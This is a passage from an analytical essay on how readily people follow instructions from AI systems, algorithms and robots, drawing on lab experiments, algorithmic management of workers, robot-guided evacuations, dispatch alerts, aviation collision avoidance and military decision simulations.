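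Small changes in how the AI was presented made a surprising difference. In the children's home experiment, the AI in the table was called "Algorithm CyBer", and the instructions described it in the third person. A third group had an AI supervisor that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie". Archie's average compliance score was 0.62, which closed two-thirds of the gap between CyBer and the human. Chatbots already have names and call themselves "I", so people may treat a chatbot-based supervisor more like Archie than like CyBer. Xu and colleagues also report that the gap disappears among people who readily see human qualities in objects. Their figures don't support this very well, because the estimated gap was 0.19 for those people and 0.30 for the others, with a wide margin of error on both.

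### Telling people to cheat

So far the evidence on unethical instructions compares AI supervisors with human ones. It doesn't show how many people would do something wrong only because an AI told them to. An experiment in *When Humans Obey AI* comes closer to measuring this. A GPT-4o chatbot acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-roll task. In tasks of this kind, people report the numbers they roll, and higher numbers usually earn them more money.

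The experiment was the last of six studies, with 972 participants in total, used to develop a questionnaire called the Obedience to AI Scale. Its ten items measure whether people see AI as a legitimate authority and whether they defer to its directives. People who scored higher cheated more after the chatbot told them to.

This does not show that the chatbot caused any cheating. The paper's abstract mentions no control group that rolled the dice without the instruction, and a correlation among people who all received it can't show how they would have behaved otherwise. Higher scores on the scale also went with the "Dark Triad" of personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). People with those traits may well cheat more whatever anyone tells them, and could simply use the chatbot's recommendation as an excuse. Randomly assigning some participants to a chatbot that told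 them to report honestly, and others to one that gave no advice, would show whether the instruction mattered.

There is better evidence on how people respond when another human asks them to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants write instructions for reporting die rolls on their behalf, then recruited 975 other people as agents to carry them out. Each agent received four instructions and saw the same ten rolls for each. The person who wrote the instruction earned more when the agent reported higher numbers.

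The agents had a financial reason to comply. They earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the instruction's writer wanted, but only for one instruction chosen at random. The ten rolls included two sixes, so an agent who reported honestly after a request for ten sixes would earn 10 cents instead of 50. Refusing cost 40 cents if that instruction was chosen, or about 10 cents on average.

Many agents refused anyway. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports 42 percent compliance with requests to cheat to the maximum. The rate was 26 percent in a second experiment, a tax game in which underreporting income took money away from the Red Cross. The agents carried out more than 96 percent of honest instructions, so they were not simply being careless. They may have complied less in the tax game because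 cheating had a more sympathetic victim, but the two tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

These rates are well below Milgram's 65 percent, perhaps partly because refusing was easy. The agents only had to type the true number. Nobody prodded them, and they never had to tell the person who wanted the money that they wouldn't help. Refusing an instruction on a screen can be just as easy, as long as the software lets the worker enter something else.

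The instructions probably did make people cheat. In separate experiments by Köbis and colleagues, at most about 5 percent of people misreported their own rolls when nobody told them what to report, compared with the 42 percent who cheated fully on request. The two groups had different incentives, so we can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the bonus for complying. Still, a stranger's note and a chance at 40 cents seem to have been enough to make a substantial minority cheat.

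All of those instructions came from people, so the figures can serve only as a benchmark for an AI supervisor. Researchers could give agents identical requests to cheat and tell half of them, truthfully, that an AI had written theirs. A benchmark of 42 percent would leave plenty of room to detect a difference in either direction, unlike in the Polish shock experiment.

### When it matters who gives the instruction

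The moral content of the instructions might explain why the source made some difference in the supervisor experiments but none in the coins task. People may think that a machine has no standing to tell them what is right, and the coins rule contained no moral claim for them to resent. Potential harm can't be the whole explanation. Following an unethical instruction might hurt someone, whereas following the coins rule hurt nobody, but Xu and colleagues also found the gap with requests to help sick children and disaster victims.

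How much people lose by obeying could also matter. Following the coins rule cost people about 30 cents on average, while the supervisors were asking for more than half of a large bonus or a day of every weekend. People might follow almost anyone's rule when they lose little by it and become choosier about whom they obey as the loss grows. Suri and colleagues tested only one amount, so their experiment can't show whether this is true. Repeating the coins task with coins worth several dollars each would test it.

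However, participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments gave away imaginary money and reported only how they thought they would respond to an algorithm. Some may have imagined ignoring a machine that they would go along with in practice, much as Milgram's students underestimated obedience. This could account for much of the gap that Xu and colleagues found, but it is harder to apply to Lanz and colleagues' final experiment, where people had a financial incentive and still resisted the AI more. The difference between real and imagined behavior therefore probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

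The best-fitting explanation is that people comply more with a human than with an AI when they expect the human to judge them for it. Xu and colleagues tested this in their remaining experiment, in which 272 participants imagined a company collecting money after an earthquake. Some read that their supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and write a personal report. Their average compliance was 0.72 with a human supervisor and 0.50 with an AI. Others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their job performance and ignore the donation. Their compliance did not differ significantly between the human and the AI.

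That second group was in a similar position to the people in the coins task, where nobody was going to judge them for pressing the button early. In both cases, the human had no detectable advantage. The explanation also fits the Manitoba participants who felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. It remains tentative, partly because Lanz and colleagues emphasize perceived mind instead. The two ideas may overlap, since people have little reason to care about being judged by something they think has no mind.

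If this is right, the home-care worker would be somewhat more likely to accept a reordered list of visits from a human dispatcher than from the scheduling system, because she would be reluctant to disappoint a person. But an employer can make software's judgments matter by attaching consequences to them. In the earthquake experiment, the compliance score averaged 0.50 for the AI supervisor that reported on donations and 0.26 across the human and AI supervisors who ignored donations.

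## Algorithms that assign, monitor and discipline workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Workers can be penalized for disobeying it, unlike participants in most of the laboratory experiments. People who renamed files for a robot could leave without penalty, but a delivery driver who ignores an app may have no work the following week.

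### How the loop works and where it breaks

Software enforces its instructions by recording whether workers follow them and tying that record to pay, ratings or continued work. When the next instruction arrives, workers remember what happened to them last time, or what happened to a colleague.

The sociologist Diana Enriquez, who has interviewed people working under such systems, describes a typical dilemma in *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (2023) for a driver with Uber or with Amazon Flex, a program in which contractors deliver Amazon packages. The app picks a street the driver knows is hazardous and tracks how closely the driver keeps to the "optimized route". A driver who leaves the route may get an automated warning and a strike, and too many strikes end the job. But staying on it may damage the car, and the repair could cost more than the trip paid. The driver often has no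 human manager to explain this to. Drivers in her account know about the strikes partly from other drivers, so the threat of a strike can influence people who have never received one.

Workers can break the loop at any step. They can get the instruction changed or switched off, keep their deviation from it out of the record (as the men in Milgram's telephone condition did), or contest the penalty. They can also comply in what the system records and compensate elsewhere.

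American truck drivers seem to have taken that last route. In December 2017, a federal rule began requiring electronic devices that log drivers' hours, which the law limits. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Arkansas found hours violations in 6 percent of inspections before the rule, 3.8 percent while enforcement was light, and 2.5 percent once it became strict, according to Supply Chain Dive. More than half of the drop came before strict enforcement began, which suggests that a reliable record changes behavior even when penalties are mild. Other changes in trucking over the same months could have contributed.

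However, accidents did not fall, and unsafe driving increased, especially among small carriers and independent drivers. The University of Arkansas describes this as possible "offense displacement", a shift from the violation the devices monitor to violations they don't. Drivers may have been speeding to cover the same distance in fewer hours. The researchers nonetheless conclude in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the rule achieved its first goal of getting drivers to comply with the limits on hours.

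Workers can shift effort in this way without breaking any rule. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real online task and told some of them that an AI would evaluate their work. Those people produced more than people with a human evaluator, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. An employer who counted only output would think the AI evaluator had worked.

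### Packers who took a bigger box

Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, receive software-generated instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers deviated from these instructions on 5.8 percent of packages, usually by using a larger box.

The study separates two reasons packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer finds a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that an item is too fragile to wedge into a corner. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't carry out the instruction precisely, perhaps because fitting everything into the small box is fiddly. Deviations increased packing time overall, presumably in part because some packers tried the small box first,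 so switching boxes to avoid trouble may often have saved no time.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages would prompt a switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. On the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and the average packing time by 4.5 percent.

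Workers can follow almost all of a system's instructions and still routinely reject one kind, which an overall average can hide. Under the original algorithm, packers rejected the box it chose for nearly a third of the targeted packages, about five times the overall deviation rate.

The researchers raised compliance by moving the instructions closer to what the packers would have done anyway, not by making the packers more obedient. How often workers deviate depends on the quality of the instructions as well as on the workers, so a better system should have a lower deviation rate even if its workers are no more deferential.

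### Advice that makes extra work

Employers can also ask workers for their opinions and build these into the instructions. Kohei Kawaguchi, an economist, tried this with a company that runs drink vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week his algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used the sales to update its estimates. In simulations it increased revenue. The workers had an incentive to increase sales, so they should have welcomed good advice.

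Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found that workers were on average reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice. Revenue did not rise, according to a summary of the experiment by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers said the extra work was the main reason for their reluctance. High performers were especially likely to ignore the advice.

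Kawaguchi also tested a version of the algorithm that used workers' own sales forecasts for new products as its starting estimates. Workers became more willing to follow the advice, and high performers became more likely than others to do so. HKUST describes the overall improvement as slight, and it is unclear why the change helped. The forecasts may have made the advice better, workers may have liked being consulted, or the advice may have moved closer to what they already planned to do, as it did for Alibaba's packers.

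Workers who did adopt the advice tended to avoid using it on high-traffic machines, where a bad choice of drinks would presumably reduce sales the most. They seem to have been testing the advice before relying on it. They were free to do this because their incentive depended on sales, not on how closely they followed the algorithm.

Workers more easily accept advice that saves them effort, even without the threat of a penalty. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* describes a randomized experiment on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, with a tool that guided workers to products in the store. The platform could not easily force workers to use the tool, but it improved efficiency by 3.29 percent and quality by 3.83 percent, and experienced workers gained the most. These figures measure performance, not how often workers followed the directions.

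### Riders who could choose

Software can also leave workers some choice. For *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* (2023), Chan, Kyung and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with members of one of Asia's largest unions for delivery riders. As Kyung describes it, one group received orders from the algorithm with no say, another chose from a list the algorithm recommended, and a third worked without the algorithm.

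Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than riders with assigned orders, but they made more profit. They also reported a stronger sense of autonomy and proficiency than riders with assigned orders or riders with no algorithm. Workers may see a short list of sensible options more as help than as supervision.

The riders' choices don't fit neatly into either of the Alibaba categories. A rider who turns down an order because the trip would use too much fuel is using local knowledge for their own benefit, while the platform may prefer the faster delivery. Whether a deviation counts as an improvement therefore depends on whose goal the researcher measures.

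Riders in the group with no say could not deviate, at least in which orders they took. If a platform reported nearly perfect compliance from such a system, the figure would mostly reflect the software's design rather than the riders' choices. The same is true of the home-care worker's app, since it has no query button.

### Amazon's managers

Supervisors also now receive instructions from software, and they have more power to resist. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about a staffing tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. The tool rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed warehouse areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which quotes the report, says the documents projected savings of $193 million a year. Some managers were overriding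 the software's recommendations or asking engineers to turn it off.

According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article about the same report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some sites had assigned too many staff, exploited loopholes in the system and "hidden" hours by editing time records by hand. The managers were breaking the loop both by rejecting the instruction and by altering the record.

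The managers mostly defended their overrides by citing what they could see on the warehouse floor. Some said the software overreacted to brief slowdowns or pulled people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a man of six foot three would be far better at a particular job than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall. That may be useful knowledge about two employees or a prejudice about age and size, and the override would look the same in the log either way. Some managers also wanted extra people to keep up their own area's productivity, which could be good for them but bad for the warehouse as a whole.

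Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. They began tracking overrides more closely, and one planning document included the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its story was wrong. The company said it was piloting the tool at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. The accounts don't include an override rate, so it's hard to tell how widespread the resistance was.

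Amazon had tried something similar in the spring of 2019, when, according to BloombergQuint, executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on a staffing program called AutoFlow. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled that the team would have done better than the software and found this "a really hard pill to swallow". At first AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes, and managers made a similar complaint about the newer tool seven years later.

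One of the 2026 documents argued that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly right, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody can see what would have happened if the manager had followed it. But if every manager must comply, Amazon also cannot see what would have happened if managers had decided for themselves. Enforcing the recommendations on a random half of shifts would allow a fair comparison.

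### Do people who override know better?

People can have a reason to override an algorithm and still be wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Overriding saved these judges no obvious effort, and they may sincerely have believed they had spotted something the algorithm missed.

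In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. When the algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers apparently had local knowledge that helped them divide up the work. In the same experiment, adding a suggested completion date to a case raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

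These results make it hard to defend a general rule about overrides. Forbidding them will waste useful knowledge in some jobs, and always allowing them will lead to worse decisions in others. A company has to compare outcomes to find out whether overrides help in a particular job. Asking workers why they deviated is not enough, because the bail judges could presumably have given reasons too. The home-care agency, for example, could check whether clients missed fewer medications on days when workers changed the order of visits, after adjusting for workers probably making more changes on harder days.

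### How Wikipedia's editors limited a bot

Automated enforcement can also lead to organized objections. In 2010, a program called ClueBot NG began removing Wikipedia edits that it classified as vandalism and sending warnings to the people who made them. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study of the rollout in which Jason Thatcher and colleagues analyzed weeks of public debate during the bot's approval process. Wikipedia's volunteer editors objected, and the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

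Much of the argument concerned the false positive rate, the share of legitimate edits that the bot wrongly classified as vandalism. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG trial page's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) preserves the discussion. The developers had started with a target of 0.5 percent and soon cut it to 0.25 percent, or one legitimate edit in 400. One editor pointed out that this sounded better than it was. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60 of them. It will also remove about 2.25 of the 900 legitimate edits, so about 3.6 percent of its removals will be mistakes:

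2.25 / (60 + 2.25) ≈ 0.036

At 2,500 removals a day, that would mean wrongly treating about 90 people a day as vandals, many of them newcomers who might never return. Another editor proposed a target of 0.1 percent. The developer first objected that there was no consensus for it, then raised the bot's threshold to reach roughly that rate.

According to the Wikipedia page *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot caught about 55 percent of vandalism at the old setting and about 40 percent at the new one, which left more for human volunteers to clean up. Using those figures in the editor's calculation gives a drop in the share of mistaken removals from about 3.9 to 2.2 percent, so the contributors had won a real improvement.

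Contributors could also resist the bot directly. It would not remove the same person's edits to the same article twice in one day, so someone it had wrongly accused could simply make the edit again. An administrator used an emergency switch to stop the bot and reversed the decision about a day later. But one person whose edit the bot had removed wrote that the warning did not make clear that undoing the removal was allowed, and that reporting the mistake looked "pretty daunting". This person had mostly ignored the reporting process and suspected that others would too. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that people accept a system's decisions, because the people who most need the appeals process may never use it.

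The editors had unusual advantages. They were volunteers who could leave without losing income, and they argued in public with the bot's developers. Dalgali and Crowston's *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots* describes a committee of bot developers, users and editors that decides whether a bot may operate, and the editors could take their case to it. Thatcher notes that contributors couldn't change the bot themselves but could appeal to people who could. Few warehouse packers and drivers can ask a committee like that to review their scheduling software, whatever legal rights they have.

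### What routine compliance can tell us

Alibaba's packers used the box they were told to use for about 94 percent of packages. Using that box hurt nobody, so the packers had no moral reason to refuse, and their compliance doesn't show whether they would follow a harmful instruction.

Even a workforce that refused every harmful order could look almost the same in the records. If one instruction in a thousand were harmful, and workers refused all of those and deviated from 5.8 percent of the rest, the overall deviation rate would rise only to about 5.9 percent. Unlike the AI agents that have begun to run shops and hire people online, scheduling and packing software can issue only a few kinds of instruction, so dangerous orders may be too rare to show up in its averages at all.

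Someone who follows hundreds of sensible instructions a day has little reason to examine each one, and may follow a harmful instruction out of habit if it arrives in the same format as the others. Participants in Milgram's experiment heard the learner pound on the wall, but on the home-care worker's screen, a dangerous delay for a diabetic client looks like any other change to the route. On a busy afternoon, she could accept it without noticing. She would then cause harm without being willing to, and experiments in which participants know about the harm can't measure how often that happens.

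Workers also seem to respond to the effort and penalties involved in complying or refusing. The vending-machine workers ignored advice that gave them more to do, and truckers broke the hours rules less often as detection and penalties increased. If workers rarely deviate, one reason may be that complying takes one tap while refusing takes a phone call, an explanation and perhaps a strike. Refusing still takes that effort when the instruction is harmful, so some people who object to a harmful order will probably follow it anyway, but we can't estimate how many from the packing data.

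Delivery riders in China offer a closer comparison. Tech Brew (2020) reports that several workers for the platforms Ele.me and Meituan said their app directed them to speed or drive against traffic to meet delivery goals, which endangers both the riders and others on the road. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how many riders slowed down and accepted the penalty. A survey of current riders wouldn't give a reliable count either, because those who refused most often may already have quit or lost their accounts.

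An employer could get a better measure by letting workers flag instructions as unsafe without penalty, then counting how often they carried out the flagged instructions anyway. Flagging would change the behavior being measured, since people who have already objected may find it easier to refuse. That effect would be a good reason for a home-care agency to let its workers flag instructions.

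## Instructions in emergencies

In an emergency, workers lose most of their usual ways to check an instruction. A warehouse packer who doubts the system's choice of box can hold the item up against it and lose a few seconds. Someone in a burning building may not know which stairwell is on fire, and trying the wrong door may use up the time they need to get out. If a system is their only source of direction, following it can be the best choice even if they think it is often wrong, since the alternative is to guess.

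People rarely panic in emergencies and tend to follow a crowd out calmly, according to research cited in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020). Confusion may be the more common problem. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. In 2001, announcements over the public address system told evacuees there to go back to their desks. People who wait for instructions are in trouble if they get none or get wrong ones.

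### The robot in the smoky hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire without warning their participants. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's account, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students. Each followed a brightly colored robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. While the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

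When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red LEDs and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly on the way to the conference room, when it went into the wrong room and circled twice.

That result leaves out a few people. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the researchers excluded two of the 30 participants for unrelated reasons and that another two stayed in the conference room. If we count the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people (93 percent) followed the robot. The group that had seen the robot fail was also small, and 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of about 80 percent.

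Both groups had a robot, so the experiment can't show how many people would have gone the same way without one. People usually leave a building by the door they came in through, which suggests the robot made a large difference. But the hallway they had entered through was filled with smoke, which gave them a reason to try another route even without the robot.

The other 16 volunteers saw worse failures. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, according to the slides for Wagner's talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the robot pointed toward a dark room with furniture blocking the way during the emergency. Most of those six still did not leave the way they had come in.

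*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw any kind of failure "followed or stood by" the robot. The 27 include all 13 people from the main experiment, so 14 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have followed or stood by it. People who only stood by the robot did not carry out its instruction, so the combined figure overstates compliance. In a real fire, though, standing by the robot could be just as dangerous as following it.

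### Why people followed it

The researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure", which would make this a case of role pressure. The setting fits that explanation because the robot had an official-looking label and had directed the visit from the start.

Wagner and colleagues report that many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. If they didn't realize they had a choice, they were neither obeying the robot nor relying on it in the usual sense. A brighter exit sign might help people in that position much more than publishing the robot's error rate would.

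Participants' answers didn't settle whether they had trusted the robot. Eighty-one percent said that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues think they inferred this afterwards from what they had done. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Some said that they had seen and smelled the smoke but hadn't felt in immediate danger, and several attributed the risk to the experiment, which is a problem for any staged emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also suggested participants were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study.

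The only people who stopped following the robot did so because of errors it made during the emergency. The others had some reason to disregard its earlier errors, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still know where the exits are, and an evacuee can't quickly check.

### When there was something else to follow

People were much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes online. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of two virtual mazes, choosing each time whether to use a guide robot. Some could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, while others had to imagine they would die if they took more than 30 seconds. Self-reported trust fell by 53 percent after the robot performed poorly. Wagner and colleagues report that decisions to follow the robot fell by 50 percent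 in the survival version and 30 percent in the bonus version.

So the threat of death, at least to a simulated character, made people more selective. Even then, some who said they no longer trusted the robot used it again because they thought it was better than no guidance. The pilot studies also showed how hard it can be to recognize that a robot has failed while following it. Some participants followed the robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

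Nayyar and Wagner tested what happens when evacuees have another source of direction. A robot led 480 online participants to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure eight around an office. The participants then had 40 seconds to escape. The robot either led them toward an exit or stood still and pointed to another robot farther along the route. In half the groups, a crowd of virtual people ran the opposite way. The two exits were out of sight and equally far away. The table gives the share of participants who followed the robot.

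| Robot's behavior | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the way, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Stands and points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Stands and points, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the leading robot was the only guide, its earlier mistake reduced following by 15 points, a difference that could be due to chance with about 60 people in each group. When participants could follow a crowd instead, the same mistake reduced following by 33 points. People seem to reject a robot's guidance over its past mistakes mainly when they have an alternative, which may help explain why nobody did so in the smoky hallway, where each person was alone with the robot.

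Screens could also explain much of the difference, because later experiments with physical robots again found that very high rates of people followed them. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm interrupted what participants thought was an ordinary robot experiment. Of the 112 participants, who took part alone or in groups, 95 percent followed the robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. In a closely related procedure, described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), an experimenter first introduced the robot and told participants that it would guide them to the task, so a person had already endorsed the robot as a guide before the alarm went off.

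Another research group got a very different result. According to Wagner's 2021 review, the physical robot in that group's experiment influenced only about 12 percent of evacuees to follow it. The experiment grew out of research on crowds, so participants may have had other people to follow, as they did in the online study.

People may also have reasons to stay. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, gave 20 participants three minutes to leave a burning virtual school while collecting items for money:

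bonus = $0.05 × (number of items)²

The first item was worth 5 cents and the tenth 95 cents, so staying became more tempting as time ran out. Anyone who failed to escape lost the whole bonus. In the first round, a robot that kept heading for the exit got people out more effectively than one that waited until they were ready. In the second round, when people knew what to expect, the robot's strategy made no clear difference. A machine that doesn't wait for people may be most useful to those who have never been through the emergency before.

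### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Suppose the home-care worker finds a client unconscious and calls for an ambulance. The dispatcher has to judge from her description whether the client's heart has stopped and someone must start chest compressions immediately. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning system analyzed emergency calls and displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the alerts helped.

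Whenever the system detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly showed dispatchers the alert or hid it. They then used a national registry to identify the 654 calls that involved real arrests and met the trial's other criteria. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests when they saw the alert (93.1 percent) and 304 of 336 when they did not (90.5 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest in both groups.

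The trial does not show that the alerts were useless, because its counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized more than 90 percent of these arrests, so even perfect compliance could not have produced a gain that large.

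The results also show that a compliance rate can be misleading, because most of what looked like compliance was agreement that dispatchers would have reached without the alert. Dispatchers reached the same conclusion as 93 percent of the correct alerts they saw and 90.5 percent of the alerts they never saw. On average, they recognized the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

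The more worrying cases are the 22 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed despite receiving an alert. They had instructions for responding to an alert but were free to ignore it. They had good reason to be skeptical, since about 82 percent of the alerts in that group were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system also did not explain how it reached its predictions. A dispatcher questioning a caller could not tell whether an alert was correct or another false alarm.

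Across both groups, following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests. It would also have upgraded 1,519 other calls to a full cardiac arrest response, about 28 for each additional arrest recognized, and increased the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many patients would survive because of the earlier help, and on who would wait longer for an ambulance. An individual dispatcher can't work that out during a call, so the service would need to decide in advance how dispatchers should respond to an alert.

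Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given dispatchers more training on the alerts. Training might have helped, but it could not have made the alerts more accurate.

### A climb order and a descend order

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an advisory, such as an order to climb or descend, usually well under a minute before the two would meet. When both aircraft have the system, it coordinates the advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS uses fixed rules instead of machine learning, but it gives people orders that they have almost no time to check.

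On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Russian jet's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about half a minute after the TCAS instructions began, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

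The controller did not know that TCAS had issued advisories. In 2004, Germany's accident investigators listed the Russian crew's continued descent and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes. They also found the rules on using TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had seconds to choose between conflicting orders from a person with recognized authority and a machine with better information.

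International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when it contradicts the controller's instructions, with narrow exceptions such as a warning that the plane is about to hit the ground. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The rule makes sense even when a person has better information than TCAS. An advisory to climb is safe partly because the other crew has an advisory to descend, so a pilot who overrides it for a sensible reason can still steer into the other plane.

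Pilots follow the advisories less consistently than the rule might suggest. In a 2007 article, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported on advisories recorded by radar around Boston. Pilots responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes in only 13 percent of cases. In 63 percent they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 percent they went the opposite way. Kuchar and Drumm thought some of the last group had seen the other aircraft and decided the advisory was unnecessary.

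The compliance rate is 13 percent or 76 percent, depending on whether slow responses count. These figures are almost two decades old and come from one area, so they may not describe pilots today. They still show that a clear rule, professional training and the risk of a collision were not enough to make pilots obey automatically. A pilot who can see the other plane has evidence that the fire-study participants lacked, but may be looking at the wrong plane.

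### Advice about whether to kill

Uncertainty can make people defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each participant did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

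The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, run online, had 423. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second, but they almost never did when it agreed. In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, which is below chance.

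The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decision was up to the participant, but neither safeguard prevented the damage. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing.

Perceived knowledge explains these results better than role pressure does. People were more likely to switch to the robot's answer if they rated it as more intelligent or had been less confident in their own answer. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If those ratings had been right, changing an uncertain answer would usually have been sensible, but participants wrongly assumed that the robot was competent.

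A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed by text. In the first experiment, the robot's physical presence in the room had no effect. A robot can lead someone down a corridor in an evacuation, but in these experiments it could only offer an opinion, which works just as well on a screen.

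Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident stranger. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets faced an imaginary war in which saving every civilian would result in 6 million deaths in total and saving every soldier would result in 4 million, with three compromises in between. Their adviser then recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

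After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The rates are almost identical, but with groups this small the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. Because every cadet received advice, some may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. Still, the second change suggests that the first advice had not given most of the 30 a settled new view.

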